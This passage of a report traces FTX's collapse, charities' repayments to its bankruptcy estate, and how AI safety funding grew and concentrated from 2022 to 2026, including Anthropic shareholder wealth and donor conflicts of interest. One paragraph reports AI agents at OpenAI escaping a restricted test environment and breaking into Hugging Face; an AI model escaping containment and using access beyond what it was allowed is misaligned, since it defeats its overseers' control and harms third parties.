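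The commenter thought fairness favored FTX's customers, because a charity at least got some useful work out of a grant, while the customers got nothing from it. The commenter would rather teach charities about the risk than write them "an insurance policy on the creditors' backs". One idea was to give a large gift strong protection from repayment claims only if the donor company had passed a comprehensive audit. Charities would then have a reason to ask for an audit before accepting the money, but FTX had auditors too, so the rule's value would depend heavily on which audits counted.

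Customers later recovered more than expected. According to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024), the estate owed them around $11 billion and had recovered as much as $16.3 billion. EV's repayment was less than 0.2% of the amount recovered. But the estate calculated what it owed from cryptocurrency prices at the time of the bankruptcy. Bitcoin's price has since risen several times over, so a customer who had kept a bitcoin on FTX got back far less than a bitcoin is now worth, even with interest.

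### Other recipients

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, decided in 2022 to repay its $1.25 million grant. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside and returned it in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. ARC called the decision straightforward because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for organizations that had already spent their grants.

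The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which helps university researchers working on existential risks, also returned all its FTX money. BERI told forum readers about its settlement because many of them had received FTX money and might face similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, about at least $6.5 million it had received. A subpoena demands information and does not itself accuse the recipient of anything. No outcome is publicly known.

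Organizations outside effective altruism also faced repayment claims. Stanford University, for example, agreed to return all of its FTX gifts, which were largely for pandemic research (Blockworks, *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*).

| Recipient | Money from FTX | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EV US | $22.54 million in 2022, and about $2.7 million earlier | Repaid the 2022 money |
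| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | The estate sought a subpoena |
| Stanford University | More than $5.5 million | Promised to return all of it |
| EV UK | $4.2 million in 2022 | Repaid all of it |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million | Settled for $1.7 million |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Returned it, less expenses |
| Goodly Institute | $685,000 | Lawsuit continuing in February 2026 |
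| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Amount not known | Returned all of it |

The estate seems to have left many small recipients alone. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes the case of Elizabeth, a freelance researcher and blogger who received $33,000 from the Future Fund. The estate's senior lawyers charged about $2,000 an hour, so that amount would have paid for about two days of one lawyer's time. She received one email that claimed to be from the estate, but it looked like a scam and nobody followed it up. The time limit for suing her passed in November 2024, only days after the estate sued Goodly.

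Elizabeth still had about a fifth of the money and decided that it wasn't hers. She argued that if people can steal for a good cause and the cause keeps the money, more people will steal, which will weaken the trust the economy depends on. She wrote to the estate for months without getting a reply, then planned to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity of a kind FTX had shown little interest in. She did not think she owed the money she had already spent or earned by working.

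A commenter agreed with this rule for individuals, since a researcher who took a grant gave up other paid work, but wanted a stricter one for charities. The commenter argued that if a cancer charity spends a fraudster's $500,000 on cancer research, it has only done what it exists to do, so repaying the money leaves it little worse off than if it had never received any. That is true over the charity's whole life, but the repayment comes out of the budget for later projects, and a charity without savings may close before it can run them.

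### What recipients changed

The best-documented changes are EV's new reserves, spending rules and break-up. When it announced the break-up, EV said the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of centralization "much more salient".

Elizabeth said giving up the money was easy more because of her savings than her honesty. As a freelancer, she was used to gaps between projects and could stop FTX's project as soon as she heard rumors of trouble. She knew someone who had quit a job and moved abroad expecting FTX to keep paying, and then had to pay to move back.

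Lightcone might have learned the same lesson, but it could not build up savings. It cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million, and at the end of 2024 it still needed to raise $3 million to survive the next 12 months. An ordinary reserve would not have covered the whole claim anyway. To be completely safe from clawbacks, a charity would have to leave each gift unspent for two to four years, which would defeat the purpose of most grants.

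There is no clear evidence that recipients began to insist on written commitments from donors, and such commitments would have done little to help them when FTX collapsed. When a company goes bankrupt, a signed pledge at best makes the recipient one of its creditors, and the estate can challenge the pledge if the company got nothing in return.

In October 2022, before FTX failed, Habryka took a first step towards legal separation by incorporating a separate nonprofit for his future projects. The trouble over FTX delayed his plans for it, and by the time the estate named the nonprofit in the lawsuit, it had done little besides receive a $50 bank deposit.

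## AI safety funding from 2022 to 2026

After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate recovered money that charities had already received. AI safety groups also lost grants that the Future Fund had promised them, and many had planned around grants it had not yet promised. The field was short of money in 2023, but by 2026 it had far more than before the collapse. One couple still provided the largest share, and the next large increase is likely to come from people who own stock in AI companies.

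### What the field lost

The Future Fund's public grants database suggests that it gave about $20 million to AI safety between February and June 2022, and about $32 million by August. The August figure was about a fifth of what the fund gave to all causes, but it may be too high because the fund may not have paid every grant it listed. Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, received $5 million, and Lionel Levine of Cornell University received $1.5 million for research on alignment theory.

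Before its collapse, FTX and its executives had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, for which FTX received shares.

No public list exists of the AI safety grants that the fund promised but never paid. In July 2022 its leaders reported that they were preparing another $25 million in grants across all causes. If a fifth again went to AI safety, that would be about $5 million, though the fund had four more months to promise more.

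The largest loss was money that people expected but had not yet received. When the Future Fund opened, its team hoped to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and perhaps as much as $1 billion. If it had settled at $300 million a year and kept giving a fifth to AI safety, the field would have received $60 million a year from it. That is three-quarters of the roughly $80 million that Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave the field in 2023. But the $60 million only reflects what people hoped for, because the fortune behind the fund depended on customers' deposits.

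People had made career decisions based on those hopes. One forum member recalled that many had quit their jobs to start AI safety organizations in 2022, then found more applicants competing for about as much money as before FTX. The same person guessed that perhaps hundreds had made costly choices because of the prospect of FTX's money.

### The shortage of 2023

In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost FTX funding to apply for its grants. It also paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it worked out how many more requests it would face. When it resumed in early 2023, it set a higher bar, so some projects it would have funded a year earlier no longer qualified.

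The Long-Term Future Fund was still short of money that September. It said it could use $450,000 a month more than it expected to have over the next six months, enough for about 18 more grants a month at its median size of about $25,000. Open Philanthropy had been supplying nearly half of the fund's income, but the two wanted to become more independent of each other, so Open Philanthropy switched to matching other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. This was a sensible way to reduce reliance on one donor, but it came when other donors were hard to find.

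The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which then distributed mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, filled part of the gap. It gave about $18 million in 2022 and $33 million in 2023. The 2023 figure comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest by the funding platform Manifund. The $15 million increase was nearly half of what the Future Fund had given to AI safety. Tallinn also paid for most of Lightspeed Grants, a new program that planned to give away $5 million. About 600 applicants requested a total of roughly $150 million. That total overstates the shortage, because people often apply to several funders for the same project, and some of the proposals were surely weak.

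FTX's failure was only one cause of the shortage. Facebook's parent company lost nearly two-thirds of its market value in 2022, which reduced the fortune behind Open Philanthropy. ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy and drew many more people into AI safety. Open Philanthropy also had too few staff to assess proposals. In September 2023 it had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, so more money alone would not have removed the delay.

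These pressures eased as Open Philanthropy hired more people and its donors became willing to spend faster. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote that better AI systems had made safety experiments more practical, which left money and talent as the main constraints. The team also simplified how it approved grants.

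### How concentrated is the money now?

The table uses Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. The last row before the total combines five smaller funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The 2026 figure covers all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate; the foundation had not published a list of these grants |
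| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | The 2026 figure is a target from a web page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A maximum that also covers other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | 100 | It gave some money in 2025, but publishes no annual total |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Dustin Moskovitz now pays for part of it |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round of grants |
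| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Both figures are estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | 17 | 53 | Partly projected from grants made so far |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving's share of the listed money falls from 72% in 2025 (409 / 566) to 54% in 2026 (1,000 / 1,852), but the 2025 column mostly records past grants, while the 2026 column combines budgets, targets and guesses. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics, so some of it will not go to AI safety.

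Another way to estimate Coefficient Giving's 2026 share is to count its known grants. By November, its database listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts. Manifund also found three AI grants missing from the database, worth at least $240 million together. If Coefficient Giving gave only this $527 million to AI safety in 2026, its share would be 38% (527 / 1,379). The count is incomplete because the year had two months left and other grants may be missing. A reasonable guess is between 38% and 54%, if the other funders give as much as Manifund expects.

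The table counts a little money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons before closing in August 2026. The overlaps Manifund describes probably account for only about 1% of the 2026 total.

A more serious problem is that the table lists grantmakers rather than donors, and two of the grantmakers may have the same donor. Moskovitz is paying for about $29 million of the $63 million in grants recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. He is also one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a grants platform started by Oliver Habryka. A charity rejected by Coefficient Giving can now apply to other people who may judge it differently, and still receive Moskovitz's money. That protects the charity against one grantmaker's mistakes, but not against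 a donor losing his fortune, as happened with FTX.

The table leaves out most government money, AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, many individual donations, and some smaller foundations, such as the Future of Life Institute, which made about $7 million in grants in 2025. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Including these sources would reduce Coefficient Giving's share of all AI safety spending, but many independent charities cannot get government contracts and do not want money from AI companies.

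### Was the lesson about one donor applied?

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, thinks the movement has learned not to depend on a single donor. The funding figures partly support this. The funders in the table other than Coefficient Giving expect to give $852 million in 2026, which is more than all the listed funders, including Coefficient Giving, gave in 2025. But if Coefficient Giving stopped its funding, many charities would still have to make deep cuts, because they have hired more staff since then.

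In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published weeks before it took its current name, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, supplied "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It wanted other donors to correct its blind spots. It said it had been slow, for example, to see that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, founded in 2023, had already been supporting such work.

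It had also found that the grants it recommended to other donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety. This was partly because Good Ventures declined to fund some promising work, and partly because some policy groups benefit from donors who share their politics or nationality. A European group, for example, may be more persuasive to European officials if its money comes from Europe.

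Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want no single source to supply more than half of their income. Under that limit, each dollar from other donors allows a charity to accept one more dollar from its main donor. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find more donors. But a strict limit also magnifies losses. If a charity at the 50% limit loses $100,000 from a smaller donor, it must replace the money or turn away $100,000 from its main donor.

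Coefficient Giving does not mention FTX among its reasons, which concern political credibility, neglected opportunities and its own mistakes, and would apply even if FTX had never existed. Charities have also seen several times since FTX's collapse that an honest donor can withdraw. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours noted that Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and organizations linked to the rationalist community. He also estimated that many AI safety organizations got about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. A charity in that position might have diversified because of FTX, because of these cuts, or because more donors had become available.

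Counting a charity's funders can give a misleading impression of its independence. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement by an AI safety research nonprofit, names five main supporters for 2025, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Coefficient Giving has also funded. Five supporters are safer than one, but without knowing how much each gave and where they got the money, an outsider cannot tell how badly FAR.AI would suffer if one stopped giving.

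Some newer funders were set up in ways that reduce dependence on a single donor. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, and says that none dominates. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first Lightcone Commons round on condition that other donors gave another $10 million. These arrangements are good protection against another collapse like FTX's, although neither funder is known to have adopted them for that reason.

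### FTX's Anthropic shares and the new wealth

FTX's most valuable purchase turned out to be its stake of about 8% in Anthropic. The bankruptcy estate sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, more than twice what FTX had paid. Pollard reports that Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Even if later share issues had reduced the stake to 2%, it would have been worth $30 billion at that price, nearly twice everything the estate recovered. Nobody could have relied on such a rise in 2024, and creditors had already waited more than a year for their money.

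Other Anthropic shareholders may now give away far more than Bankman-Fried promised. The company's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial share price. Employees can also donate shares through a matching program. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company gave three shares for each one that participating early employees donated, and that about half of the staff take part. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion.

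Very little of the Anthropic money has reached AI safety groups so far. Manifund's 2026 figures therefore mostly reflect older fortunes, though the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is already 13% of the total. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Donors are also free to choose other causes, such as global health, and the founders' pledges are not legally binding.

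Anthropic itself also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the initial price, into a public benefit fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that the fund might donate to nonprofits or help workers harmed by AI, and says the fund's Anthropic shares would not pay for lobbying or political giving. It also says that Anthropic's own AI safety research would stay inside the company. The fund should not be counted as money for independent AI safety work. When Anthropic announced the commitment, it still needed stockholder approval.

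### How the new dependence differs from the old one

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argues that gifts from Anthropic's staff are safer than FTX's were. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he said that employees earned their shares legitimately, so a crash would not lead to repayment claims like those that followed FTX's collapse. Anthropic also earns real revenue from a product. These large differences mean a charity could probably keep what it had already received.

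A crash could still wipe out the expected gifts. In March 2026 Transformer, a publication about AI funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, estimated that the pledges of Anthropic's founders were worth $37.8 billion. By November they were worth nearly three times as much because Anthropic's valuation had risen, and they could shrink as quickly. Even though nobody had lied to it, a charity that hired staff in November because of these pledges would be repeating the mistake that Future Fund grantees made.

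Having many donors gives less protection when they all own the same shares. Suppose a charity has five donors, each with a 10% chance of having to stop giving next year. If their fortunes are unrelated, the chance that all five stop is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five hold mostly Anthropic shares, and the only danger is a crash in the share price, the chance is one in ten. A charity can reduce the risk by selling donated shares as soon as it receives them and spending only what it has in cash. It could also look for donors whose wealth does not depend on AI.

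*The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, a September 2026 TNW article, warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies will increasingly depend on the value of those companies. If their shares fell sharply, there would be less money for scrutiny just when it might be needed most. The article discusses an incident that July, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November.

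The argument works better as a warning about the future than as a description of Redwood, whose grant came from a funder that still relies mostly on a Facebook fortune. A crash also might not increase the need for scrutiny. Companies with less money might train fewer dangerous systems, or they might cut their safety teams first and take more risks to survive. If they took more risks, a charity that had saved money during the boom would be especially valuable.

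### Accepting money from the people under scrutiny

Even if the share price never falls, an organization that evaluates Anthropic may hesitate to criticize the company if donations from Anthropic's employees fund its salaries. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has noted that the company's employees could become major donors to nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Anthropic's safety policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a nonprofit that owns no shares can still depend on the goodwill of shareholders.

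Transformer found that organizations handle this conflict very differently:

- METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says its practice is usually stricter than that, and that it has turned down donations to stay impartial.
- Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from employees of leading AI companies.

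METR's rule is the easiest for outsiders to trust, but it would cost the field funding if every group adopted it, because AI company employees may soon be the richest people who care about AI safety. Astralis goes further and accepts no money from major AI companies or any of their employees. A research group that never evaluates a company needs such a rule less than an auditor does. But if a group publishes no policy, donors and readers cannot check whether it follows one, a complaint that critics made about EA grantmakers in the years after FTX collapsed.

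A donor's influence can also affect which organizations exist. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Berger addressed a similar suspicion in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, adding that his organization lacked the personal stakes that others had in the rivalry between AI companies.

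Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their shares to a nonprofit, which they have not named, so that they would not profit personally. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. This removes a financial motive for shaping AI policy to suit those companies. It does not answer Elmore's charge, since a grantmaker may prefer groups that work with AI companies simply because it thinks they do more good. The remedy for that is to have other funders who disagree.

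### How much did FTX's collapse slow AI safety work?

The collapse's long-run effect on AI safety funding looks small. If the Future Fund had given AI safety the hypothetical $60 million a year in 2023 and 2024, the total would have been $120 million, or about three and a half months of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. By then, Coefficient Giving alone was giving the field more in a year than the Future Fund had given to all causes combined. Its giving grew for reasons unrelated to FTX, including faster progress in AI and a larger grantmaking staff.

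The effect of the collapse on the field depends on the comparison. The field lost a second large funder relative to a world in which Bankman-Fried's fortune was real. If FTX had never existed, the field would have missed some useful research in 2022 but avoided losing time to lawsuits, emergency fundraising and abandoned plans. Nobody has measured the value of that research or the harm from the disruption, so it is unclear whether FTX left the field better off than if it had never existed.

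Later funding can't always make up for an earlier shortage. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project meant to prepare people for careers in AI safety. It began with five fellows. The program, now called MATS, trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time on AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving uses it as an example of how early grants compound. If a similar project closed in early 2023 for lack of $250,000, a donor could start another in 2026, but it would lack the three years of graduates the first could have produced. This is a reason to think the shortage may have mattered more than its size suggests, but not evidence that it did, since most small projects do not grow as MATS did.

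The field also lost a chance at independent judgment from a second large funder. Open Philanthropy was slow to expand technical safety grants in 2024, and the Future Fund could have moved sooner. But several of the Future Fund's staff knew Open Philanthropy well, and the fund's chief executive had worked there, so the two might have made the same mistake.

The collapse probably delayed some AI safety work by months, and a few projects by much longer, without changing the field's overall growth by 2026. It probably hurt people seeking small grants more than most, because they had few other options. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded grants fell from 100 to 200 a year through 2024 to 20 in 2025, mostly for reasons unrelated to FTX. Fast, small grants became widely available again in 2026, when BlueDot Impact, a former Effective Ventures project, made more than 1,200 of them.
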